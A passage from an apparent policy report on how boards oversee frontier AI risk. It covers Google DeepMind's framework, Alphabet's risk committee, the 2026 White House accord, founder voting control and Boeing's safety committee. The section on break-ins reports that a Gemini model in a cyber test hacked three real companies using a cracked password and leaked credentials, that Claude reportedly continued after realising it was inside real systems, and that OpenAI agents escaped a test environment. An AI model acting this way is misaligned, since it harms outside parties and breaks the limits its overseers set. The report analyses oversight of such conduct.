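That rule requires prior approval, but the framework's rules on releases do not identify the "appropriate governance function". The one-paragraph governance section refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" and names no council, executive or committee of directors. The function is probably the Launch Review forum, at least for ordinary cases, since that forum approves releases. It is harder to guess who would settle a dispute within the forum. Frontier Risk's newsletter analysis, *Google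 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), considered the new version an improvement but called its governance section thin and objected that Google still relied on its own judgment.

The approving body can waive the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. When judging the danger of misuse, it can also consider that a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker protections. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework does not require directors to approve a decision that depends heavily on such a comparison, so executives could accept the argument without any director hearing it.

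The framework covers some internal deployment. If a model could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the governance function must also approve internal uses that Google considers high-risk. For misuse, Google requires this approval only for external releases, because it believes background checks and access restrictions adequately limit the risk from its own staff. Google can continue training a model without a finding that its deployment safeguards are adequate, but it must still protect the model's weights against theft.

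Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year and checks whether the company has followed it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the result. That phrase could include Alphabet's board but could equally mean a council of executives.

If the forum approved a model that Legg thought too dangerous, he could object to Kavukcuoglu and then to Pichai. He might also be able to bypass them, because Alphabet lets managers with authority over risk speak personally to its risk committee at any time. The committee could question Pichai and report to the full board, but it could not itself stop the launch.

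### Alphabet's risk committee

Until October 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board oversaw nearly all of the company's risks. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) quotes a list that includes finance, privacy, competition, civil rights, sustainability and the company's reputation. The board then divided these duties. The Audit Committee kept oversight of the accounts, the auditors and the reliability of Google's operations, and a new Risk and Compliance Committee took over "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks".

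The new committee has the same three members as the existing one. Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, chairs both. The other two members are Marty Chávez, a partner at an investment firm, and Robin Washington, the president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. All three are independent under Nasdaq rules.

The charter that Alphabet's board adopted for its Risk and Compliance Committee on October 22, 2025 does not mention AI. The committee's purpose is to "assist the Board in its oversight", so its power is advisory. It reviews risks, receives reports and makes recommendations. The main thing it can approve on its own is a change to Alphabet's code of conduct.

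Frontier models could still come before the committee, because a dangerous release would create legal, operational and reputational risks. In his letter to shareholders, the board's chair, John Hennessy, connected the new committee with the "unique issues posed by emerging technology" as generative AI develops. The charter also lets the committee take up any topic that it or the board chooses, but excludes risks that the full board or another committee oversees directly. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) assigns product innovation and cybersecurity to the full board. A model that broke into other companies' computers would pose both cybersecurity and operational risks, so the board and the committee could each reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

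The committee must meet at least four times a year. It met once in 2025, in the ten weeks after the board created it. That year the Audit Committee met 13 times and the full board eight times. Washington also chairs the compensation committee, which met five times. In total, the bodies on which she now sits held 27 meetings that year, while she was a senior executive at another company. Quarterly meetings that must also cover lawsuits, new regulations and compliance programs around the world leave little time to review a particular model's test results.

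Alphabet has not published a schedule for briefing directors on frontier AI. Management gives the board and its committees a company-wide risk assessment every year, and the committee receives other reports "as necessary or appropriate". In an earlier proxy statement, Alphabet (2024) said regular reports from the old committee and senior management had kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing its AI strategy. But directors could discuss strategy at every meeting without ever seeing the evidence that a model was safe to release.

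The White House accord, which Pichai signed on September 29, 2026, asks Alphabet, too, for an independent board committee on safety. According to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*, that committee should receive reports from internal teams and outside auditors. The Risk and Compliance Committee is the natural choice. Its charter is flexible enough that the board could assign it this role without amending the text, but outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the board had done so.

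### Shareholder proposals and the founders' votes

Since at least 2023, some investors have tried to get Alphabet to give a committee clearer responsibility for these risks. A proposal that year asked for a new risk oversight committee, citing doubts that the existing committee could keep up with privacy, content and AI. The proposal won 8.40% of the votes, according to ICCR (2023), an investor coalition that promotes corporate responsibility. Two years later the board set up a risk committee on its own initiative.

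A narrower proposal, published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), would have added a line to the old committee's charter making it responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities. The shareholders behind it said it was unclear how the board settled conflicts between the AI Principles and the company's financial goals. Adding the line would have required almost nothing of the company, but the new committee's charter still lacks it.

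Shareholders put another proposal on board oversight of AI to the annual meeting on June 5, 2026. SHARE (2026), a Canadian organization that works with investors, argued that a formal mandate would make clear who was accountable and allow problems to reach directors in time. It also objected that the board had removed civil and human rights from the committee's responsibilities in October 2025. Alphabet's board replied that all its directors were responsible for the human rights risks of AI, and recommended voting against all ten shareholder proposals on the ballot, including this one.

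Page and Brin could decide the outcome by themselves. Most of their shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, a combined 52.7%, although they own only about 11% of the shares that can vote. They could also defeat another 2026 proposal, which asked Alphabet to give all shareholders equal voting rights.

The founders' votes also make the published totals understate support among other shareholders. If Page and Brin cast the same 52.7% against the 2023 proposal, its 8.40% would represent about 18% of everyone else's votes, which is still a clear defeat. Many large investors evidently did not think Alphabet needed the committee, or were content to follow the board. The proposals on AI oversight only asked the directors to act, so even a majority would not have given any committee new powers.

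### Late documents and three break-ins

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model. It published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, some weeks later. Critics complained that the card was late and gave too little detail.

When a model card is late, outsiders cannot check what Google's tests found before people start using the model, though the delay does not mean that Google skipped the tests. The current framework requires an assessment before a first release, but its disclosure section mainly covers telling governments about models that pose a serious unmitigated danger. The Launch Review forum could close the gap by refusing to approve a model until its card is ready. That decision belongs at the forum's level, and a committee of directors would be unlikely to hear about one missing document unless it raised a wider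 question about Google's reputation.

The second case was more serious. In May 2026, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several laboratories, was measuring a Gemini model's skill at cyberattacks. It told the model to obtain information from a fictional company, but the test environment mistakenly had internet access, and a real company had the same name. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the model cracked a password to enter the real company's service. In two other runs, it found login details that other companies had left in public code repositories and used them to get into those companies' systems.

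Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, its vice president for security engineering, said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test. The company did not count the behavior as misalignment because, it said, Gemini stopped each time it realized it had entered a real system. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, also thought the details pointed to human error.

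Google had not planned to tell the public, which it considered unnecessary because the companies had suffered no harm and, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), because it believed its safety checks had worked. The three companies found out, and a spokesperson said Google had notified the authorities, Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which summarizes a Guardian article, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their own cases voluntarily.

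TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google in its headline of keeping the incident quiet "for months". That may be a little harsh, because Irregular told the affected laboratories in late July. If Google first heard of the break-ins then, it had known for about seven weeks.

Adkins is the most senior person these accounts connect with Google's response, and none of them mentions a council or a committee of directors. Someone at Google decided that the model's behavior was not misalignment and that the public did not need to know. Both judgments were defensible, though also convenient for the company. Gemini did behave better than Claude, which, according to ETV Bharat, carried on after realizing it had reached real companies. But an independent reviewer could have asked whether a model that guesses passwords on the open internet should count as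 safe because it later stops.

The framework did not clearly require anyone to ask that question. Its approval rule applies to external releases and high-risk internal uses, and a capability test run by a contractor fits neither description well. Google promises to learn from incidents, but it requires the governance function to review them only when they lead to important changes to a safety case.

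Alphabet's risk committee had a better basis for getting involved, because it can investigate any matter that comes to its attention and it reviews what Alphabet tells shareholders about major risks. But a committee that meets quarterly could have had no scheduled meeting between late July and September 18. Unless a manager called him, Ferguson may have learned about the break-ins from the newspaper.

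### Google's defense and the six questions

Alphabet's board gave its fullest defense of its structure when it opposed the 2026 proposal on AI oversight. It said the whole board was ultimately responsible for the risks of AI, that its committees already covered different aspects of them, and that the directors' "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" made a prescribed structure unnecessary. The directors include Hennessy, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering at Caltech. When Pichai signed the accord, he pointed to the tests Google runs to find misuse or misalignment before its products go on sale.

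The board's first argument is a good one. AI is now central to almost everything Alphabet sells, and directors who left it to three colleagues might stop paying attention. A full board can also order Pichai to hold back a model, which the risk committee cannot. But seven independent directors share the task with Pichai and the two founders, and none of the seven has the specific duty of asking about the next Gemini model. The board's technical expertise also does not obviously extend to its risk committee, since Hennessy and Arnold both sit on the nominating committee instead. Any Alphabet director may attend the risk committee's meetings, including Hennessy, Arnold and Pichai.

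The committee's members are fairly safe from removal by Pichai. The board can replace them at any time, but if all ten directors voted and the three members opposed the change, Pichai and the founders would need the support of three of the other four independent directors. OpenAI's committee is less protected from OpenAI's chief executive. The founders are a greater threat to the members than Pichai is, because they have enough votes to choose Alphabet's directors and to remove them without cause.

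Alphabet's directors are also better equipped than OpenAI's to investigate for themselves. The risk committee can see all the company's books, records and facilities, question any employee, and hire lawyers or technical advisers at Alphabet's expense without asking management. It could commission its own review of a Gemini model at any time, but it does not automatically receive evidence like the Risk Reports that Anthropic's directors get.

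The committee has no power to delay a release. Its brief is wide enough to include training and internal deployment, but it can only discuss them. Executives decide what the framework requires at each stage, and if the committee does nothing, their decision stands.

Outside enforcement depends mainly on the laws that apply to any listed company. Alphabet has no agreement like the one that lets California insist on the powers of OpenAI's committee, and the White House accord is voluntary. Alphabet's directors also have no duty like OpenAI's rule that safety decisions must ignore shareholders' financial interests. They must own at least $1 million of Alphabet's stock, and the company expects them to represent the interests of shareholders as a whole. Shareholders could sue the directors for failing to oversee a serious danger, as Boeing's did, and the founders could not simply vote such a suit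 down. The shareholders would probably have to show that the directors had no real system for learning about the danger or had ignored clear warnings.

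## The White House accord of 2026, and companies whose founders control the votes

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement in which they promised that a committee of independent directors would oversee the safety of their frontier models. "Super intelligence" is the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, its president, for OpenAI. Zuckerberg and Musk each have majority voting control of their companies, and Google's founders together have majority control of theirs, so they can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee them.

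### An agreement the industry drafted

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the large AI companies could all accept, and shared a draft with other executives before they met Trump.

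According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police". In June he had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring judged in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House had since gone "in the other direction". The accord is also voluntary, but it relies on the companies to check themselves, with help from outsiders they hire, rather than on the government.

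Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### The four layers

The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

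1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
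4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

If an AI agent escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in May 2026, the controls should raise an alert. If staff misunderstood the alert, the internal team should notice that monitoring had failed, and if that team missed it too, the external auditor might still catch it. The directors would hear from each group, so one mistaken judgment would be less likely to keep them from learning of the escape.

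These separate reports are the best feature of the fourth layer. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has depended heavily on briefings from executives, and Alphabet's risk committee has no published schedule for hearing about frontier models. The accord also covers training, which is outside the explicit power of OpenAI's committee.

### What the companies did not promise

The accord does not give the committee the power to stop a release. The duty to "ensure" that problems are fixed comes closest, since directors would need some power to give orders to fulfill it, but a company could fix a problem after launch. If an external auditor found in December that a company's monitors missed one escape in ten, the committee could demand better monitors by March, and the company could still start selling the model in January. The committee could hold the model back only if the full board had given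 it that authority.

The companies also did not define "independent". They could use a stock exchange's test, which looks mainly at a director's ties to the company, or a stricter one that also covers friendships and shared investments with the chief executive. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that they had not agreed on a common auditor or method of testing either. One company's auditor might therefore examine months of internal records while another's reads a summary.

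The text set no deadlines, but officials and the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting on December 3. According to Reuters, the White House said that by December 31 the companies would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they would have minimum standards for those controls. Each company would "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

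The company can hire its auditor a month before the committee has to meet, so the directors may inherit an auditor that executives chose. By contrast, American law makes the audit committee of a listed company responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the firm that audits its accounts. The safety committee could also have to review compliance with standards that the company finished only days before.

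The accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. On October 4, Trump formed a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The December meeting gave its members a part in following up on the promises but no way to punish anyone who broke them.

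A company that falsely claims compliance could still face legal action. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on the company's public assurances about safety, and a company that announced a committee that never met could face a similar claim. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead Trump's task force, can also act against companies that deceive consumers. These risks fall mainly on companies that make detailed public statements, which gives companies a reason to announce as little as possible.

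### Which committees will do the work

According to Reuters' account of the December meeting, the White House gave a date for the committees to meet but did not name them. Anthropic and Alphabet already have risk committees that could take on the role. OpenAI's obvious choice is its Safety and Security Committee, but that is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Two of the committee's members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not on the board of the company that builds the models.

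OpenAI could satisfy the accord by designating the existing committee, arguing that the Foundation controls the company. Or it could set up another committee on the company's board, perhaps with the three safety committee members who have votes there. That would give voting directors a clearer role, but it could exclude Kolter and Christiano, the two machine learning researchers, from the group that receives the auditors' reports.

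It is unclear which board xAI's promise applies to. Musk signed for xAI, but Reuters lists SpaceX, his rocket company, among the companies that met officials in December, and CBS News calls the AI business SpaceXAI. If the promise applies to SpaceX's board, the committee will answer to directors who also oversee rockets and satellites.

### Ten votes for each share

Some founders, like Google's, keep a special class of shares that usually carry ten votes each, known as super-voting shares, and sell the public shares that carry one vote. If a founder owns all the super-voting shares, and they make up a fraction *f* of the company's stock, the founder's share of the votes is

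10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*) = 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*).

The founder's share of the votes exceeds one half when *f* is more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%. A founder can therefore sell most of the company and still decide every ordinary vote.

Zuckerberg held roughly 13.6% of Meta's shares in 2025, nearly all of them super-voting. By this formula, that gave him about 61% of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

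Musk's hold on SpaceX is stronger. Before SpaceX combined with xAI, he had about 42% of its equity and about 79% of its votes. The combination and later share sales will have changed these figures, but to reduce his share to half the votes, SpaceX would have to add new votes equal to 58% of the old total and give him none of them.

Supporters of this structure argue that it lets founders ignore short-term pressure from investors. This can help safety, because a founder with a majority of the votes can postpone a profitable model even if other shareholders object. But those shareholders can also do little to stop a founder who wants to release a model.

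### How a founder can replace an independent director

A director of Meta can pass every common test of independence and still owe the seat to Zuckerberg's votes, because those tests cover ties such as jobs, payments and family.

If a Meta safety committee refused to allow a release, Zuckerberg could ask the full board to change the committee's members. If the board refused, he could vote against the members at the next annual election. Under Delaware's default rules, he would not have to wait for the election, because holders of a majority of the votes can remove directors without giving a reason, and can usually do so in writing without calling a meeting. A new board could then appoint a new committee.

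Eddie Lampert, who controlled the American retailer Sears Hometown, did something similar in 2019. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate one of the company's two businesses. Lampert believed this would destroy value, so he used his votes to remove two directors who supported the plan and to change the bylaws in a way that obstructed it. In 2024, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Lampert had acted in good faith and so had not breached his duties by intervening, but found him liable over the price of the buyout that followed.

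Conrad Black lost at Hollinger because he was trying to get around an agreement he had broken. If Zuckerberg or Musk honestly believed a committee was being too cautious, his position would be more like Lampert's. A court would probably find such a claim plausible, because many people in the industry believe that delay has downsides.

Removing directors would still attract attention. A listed company must promptly disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and the director can attach a letter giving their reasons. If a whole committee resigned over an unsafe model, it could seriously damage the founder's standing with customers, employees and regulators. The threat of resigning together may be the directors' strongest leverage at a company like Meta, though they can carry it out only once.

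Meta provides a precedent for stronger protection. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion and agreed to create an independent privacy committee on its board. A separate independent committee would nominate the members, and an outside assessor would report to them every quarter. Zuckerberg also had to certify the company's compliance personally. His votes still elected the board, but only a supermajority of directors could dismiss members of the privacy committee.

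The accord has a similar structure, with internal controls, an outside assessor and an independent committee, but it gives the committee's members none of those protections. Zuckerberg accepted the stronger version when a regulator had a case against him, whereas the accord, which he helped to draft, leaves the details to each company.

### What Meta and xAI have done about AI

Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee as well as the privacy committee, and either could take on the accord's work. But under Meta's published safety rules, managers make the decisions about dangerous models. The company commits to stop developing a model if safeguards fail, but only when the model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters it lists. The commitment would not apply if a competitor's model could already enable the same harm, and Meta does not clearly assign that judgment to independent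 directors.

In September 2026, while other chief executives were calling for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The delay is evidence that Meta will hold back a model, but outsiders can learn little from it about Meta's board, because Zuckerberg could have ordered the delay alone and no committee could have forced him to accept it for long.

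xAI's record is weaker. Its rules allow it to shut down a system temporarily if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", but they say only that it "may" do so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that xAI had put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its rules and then left them out of the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, the model it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results.

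An independent committee could have asked why the thresholds disappeared just after a model passed them. There may have been a good reason, such as a poorly designed threshold, but xAI's rules did not require anyone to explain the change to directors.

### Scores for governance

Stelling, Murray and their colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They examined the safety rules of 12 companies, including all six signatories of the accord, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. Governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audits, board oversight, safety culture and openness.

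A researcher scored each company on each criterion, using seven levels from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for governance. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so workable ideas for improvement already exist.

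| Signatory | Overall | Governance | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 0% | 10% or less |

The last two columns correspond roughly to the accord's second and fourth layers. On external audits, the third layer, Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, scored higher on governance than four signatories.

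OpenAI's 90% should be treated with some caution because Stelling and colleagues awarded it for the oversight role that the company's Preparedness Framework gives the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's power to stop a release comes from the agreements with Delaware and California, which were outside the study. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, for rules under which the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Naver's commitment is stronger than OpenAI's, but the company came second to last overall.

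The researchers acknowledged that they had measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also took each company's rules at face value, so a company with careful private practices could score badly and one that broke its promises could score well. Their ranking differs from that of AI Lab Watch, another group that rates the companies, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also looked at things such as safety research. The researchers disclosed a conflict of interest because SaferAI had helped write the rules of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

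The study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which did not mention a board risk committee. Anthropic has since disclosed that it has one, dropped its main promise to pause, and given its Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviewers, so a new score could be higher or lower. Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework in April 2026, but its governance section was still thin. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under the framework the study had scored, and was working on changes to it in the autumn.

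The accord could raise these scores without changing much inside the companies. If Meta and xAI each adopted rules giving a board committee reports and the power to question executives, they might score as well as OpenAI on that criterion, even though Zuckerberg and Musk could still replace the committee members.

### What the law requires

The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, El Cronista reported. But the signatories accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, binding rules come from the European Union and American states.

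| Rule | Board committee | Disclosure | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes, but "independent" is undefined | None required | Yes, by an auditor the company hires |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (optional way to comply with a binding law) | One accepted way to assign oversight | Safety rules and reports go to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
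| California's SB 53 (binding since January 2026) | No | Companies publish their safety rules | No audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | No | Companies publish their safety rules and report serious incidents | No audit required |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a board committee. It imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose risks on a very large scale, and a company can show that it meets them by signing the Code of Practice. A signatory must make someone responsible for overseeing these risks, and can do so by assigning the task to a committee of its supervisory directors or to another suitable independent body, such as a council. The body can therefore be outside the board, though one made up of executives would be hard to describe as independent.

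Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. It must still comply with the AI Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the provision on oversight, so the Code gives Musk a firmer reason to set up a committee than the accord does. Like the accord, the Code doesn't protect the committee's members from a controlling shareholder.

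California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their rules for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal deployment. A developer that breaks its own rules can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues noted that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Large developers must also give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

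The law also lets companies make a committee's powers enforceable. If xAI wrote into its published rules that a model could not be released without the committee's consent, Musk would risk a fine by ignoring a refusal. A fine of $1 million would not deter a company of that size by itself, but the state's lawsuit would be public. A company can revise its rules, as xAI did with its thresholds, although California requires it to publish and explain important changes. The law also gives companies a reason not to write down such a power, since vague promises are harder to break.

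Federal policy could still change. Clayton has said his task force will review existing law and consider what Congress could do, and he pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the banks. The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it and just after the companies' board committees are supposed to have met.

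## Boeing and the banks: what such committees have achieved elsewhere

Boeing had no board committee devoted to aircraft safety until 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The committee it then created resembles those that the White House accord asks AI companies to have. In January 2024, more than four years after the committee was created, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Audit committees and bank risk committees have firmer powers than Boeing's committee because American law prescribes those powers.

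### What Boeing's directors did not hear

In both crashes, new software pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor had given a false reading. Boeing's stockholders sued the directors, arguing that their failure to oversee safety had cost the company billions of dollars. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) let most of the claim go ahead. She was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, so she had to accept the stockholders' well-supported allegations as true. Her opinion is therefore not a verdict, though much of it draws on Boeing's own minutes and emails.

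From 2011, Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. When the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, no director asked whether the larger engines would affect safety, according to three people present. The board then gave the chief executive full authority to settle the design and build the aircraft without returning to the board.

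Boeing had an internal council, the Safety Review Board, to which staff could report safety concerns. Middle managers ran it, and it had no way of reporting to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory warned his superiors that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. Some complaints like his reached senior management, but none reached the board.

The first crash, of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, was on October 29, 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, soon estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected the software, and Boeing's own analysis produced the same estimate. But Dennis Muilenburg, who was both chief executive and chairman, told the directors that the aircraft was safe. He first wrote to them a week after the crash, and invited them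 to an "optional" call on November 23. At their December meeting they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they decided to postpone any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. The second crash, in Ethiopia, happened two weeks later.

The directors changed course in April 2019, after the FAA had grounded the fleet. They discussed the 737 MAX for more than two hours and set up a temporary committee to examine how Boeing designed and built aircraft. It held 18 sessions with experts, but its chairman, Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director at more than half of them. On the committee's advice, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August and, a month later, an organization to pass employees' safety concerns upward. By late 2019, Muilenburg was receiving weekly reports on problems that engineers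 had raised. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the aircraft soon after the first crash.

His admission is the best evidence in the case that reporting lines matter, although he was an executive with a reason to blame the system. But information alone would not have been enough. In November 2018 the directors read in the press that Boeing had withheld information about the software from pilots, and they accepted Muilenburg's denial. A safety committee might have asked for the FAA's estimate, but only if its members doubted what the chief executive told them.

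### The duty to try

The stockholders relied on a duty that the Delaware courts set out in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors can breach this duty by making no real attempt to set up a system that reports problems to the board, or by knowingly ignoring what such a system reports. Either way, a stockholder must show that the directors acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were failing in their duties and were not merely careless. The court in that case called this possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

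The claim nearly disappeared in practice until the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in a case about Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. The company had to recall all its products in 2015 after listeria, a dangerous bacterium, killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) found the stockholder's case strong enough to proceed. Management had received repeated positive tests for listeria over two years, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

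Blue Bell's directors argued that government inspectors visited the factories regularly and that managers briefed the board on operations. Strine rejected both arguments. Meeting a regulator's requirements showed only that managers were following standard rules, and accepting general briefings as enough would excuse almost any board, since managers discuss operations at nearly every meeting. Directors had to "try" to put in place a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central risks. An AI company therefore could not rely on having outside testers if its directors had no arrangement for hearing the testers' findings.

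The court asked no more than that, and said it was not examining how well a board's system had worked. Strine explained that stockholders usually lose such cases because the company can point to a relevant committee, a regular reporting procedure or an outside auditor. He cited dismissed cases against a bank that paid $50 million over failures to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, against General Motors after customers died, and against Citigroup after it lost billions on subprime mortgages.

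This creates an awkward incentive for AI companies, because setting up a safety committee and sending it quarterly reports may protect directors from lawsuits even if the committee never changes a decision. Stockholders could still argue that the directors ignored clear warnings, as Boeing's stockholders did about the period between the two crashes. But they would have to prove that the warnings reached the board, and a committee that management briefs selectively might never receive them.

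The duty also fits some AI companies better than others. Strine stressed that Blue Bell made essentially one product and that food safety was "mission critical" to it. Zurn said the same of aircraft safety at Boeing, and noted that outside regulators also policed it. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models about as heavily as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, while Alphabet could argue that its business is much broader. All three could argue that they have fewer binding safety rules to comply with than food or aircraft makers do. The duty protects the company's value, so an accident that hurt strangers without costing the company much would give stockholders little to sue over.

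Marchand also dealt with independence. W.J. Rankin, a Blue Bell director, had once voted against the chief executive's side on whether one person should be both chief executive and chairman. The lower court took this as a sign of independence. Strine disagreed because Rankin owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him, and it is harder to sue a benefactor than to vote against one. A safety committee's members may likewise be independent enough to ask for more tests but not to cancel the chief executive's most important launch.

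### What the Boeing lawsuit produced

In November 2021, Boeing's directors agreed to settle the stockholders' lawsuit for $237.5 million. Insurers would pay this to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the stockholders' lawyers, according to Carrier Management. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by Lieff Cabraser, one of the stockholders' law firms, describes the settlement as the largest of its kind in the Delaware Court of Chancery. It was about 1% of the $22.5 billion in costs that Boeing had estimated in 2020. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, and The Daily Herald reported that they would not have to pay anything themselves.

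Boeing also agreed to change how it was run, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. It would add a director with safety expertise within a year, make sure that at least three directors had such expertise, and amend its bylaws to require an independent chairman. It would also publish annual reports on safety improvements and, for at least five years, have an ombudsperson to help employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf and feared retaliation for raising concerns.

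The ombudsperson would report to the chief aerospace safety officer, an executive, not to the Aerospace Safety Committee. An employee with a complaint about senior managers would still depend on one of them to pass it on, unless Boeing offered another route. The bylaw on the chairman was a stronger reform, because it took away a post that had let Muilenburg lead the meetings at which the directors were supposed to question him.

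The committee remains advisory. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) states its purpose as "assisting the Board" in overseeing the safe design, production and operation of the company's products. The committee must have at least three members, all independent directors, with relevant expertise "to the extent possible". It resembles OpenAI's committee in expertise and independence, but its stated purpose includes nothing like the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release.

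### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing had delivered the aircraft three months earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing before the accident.

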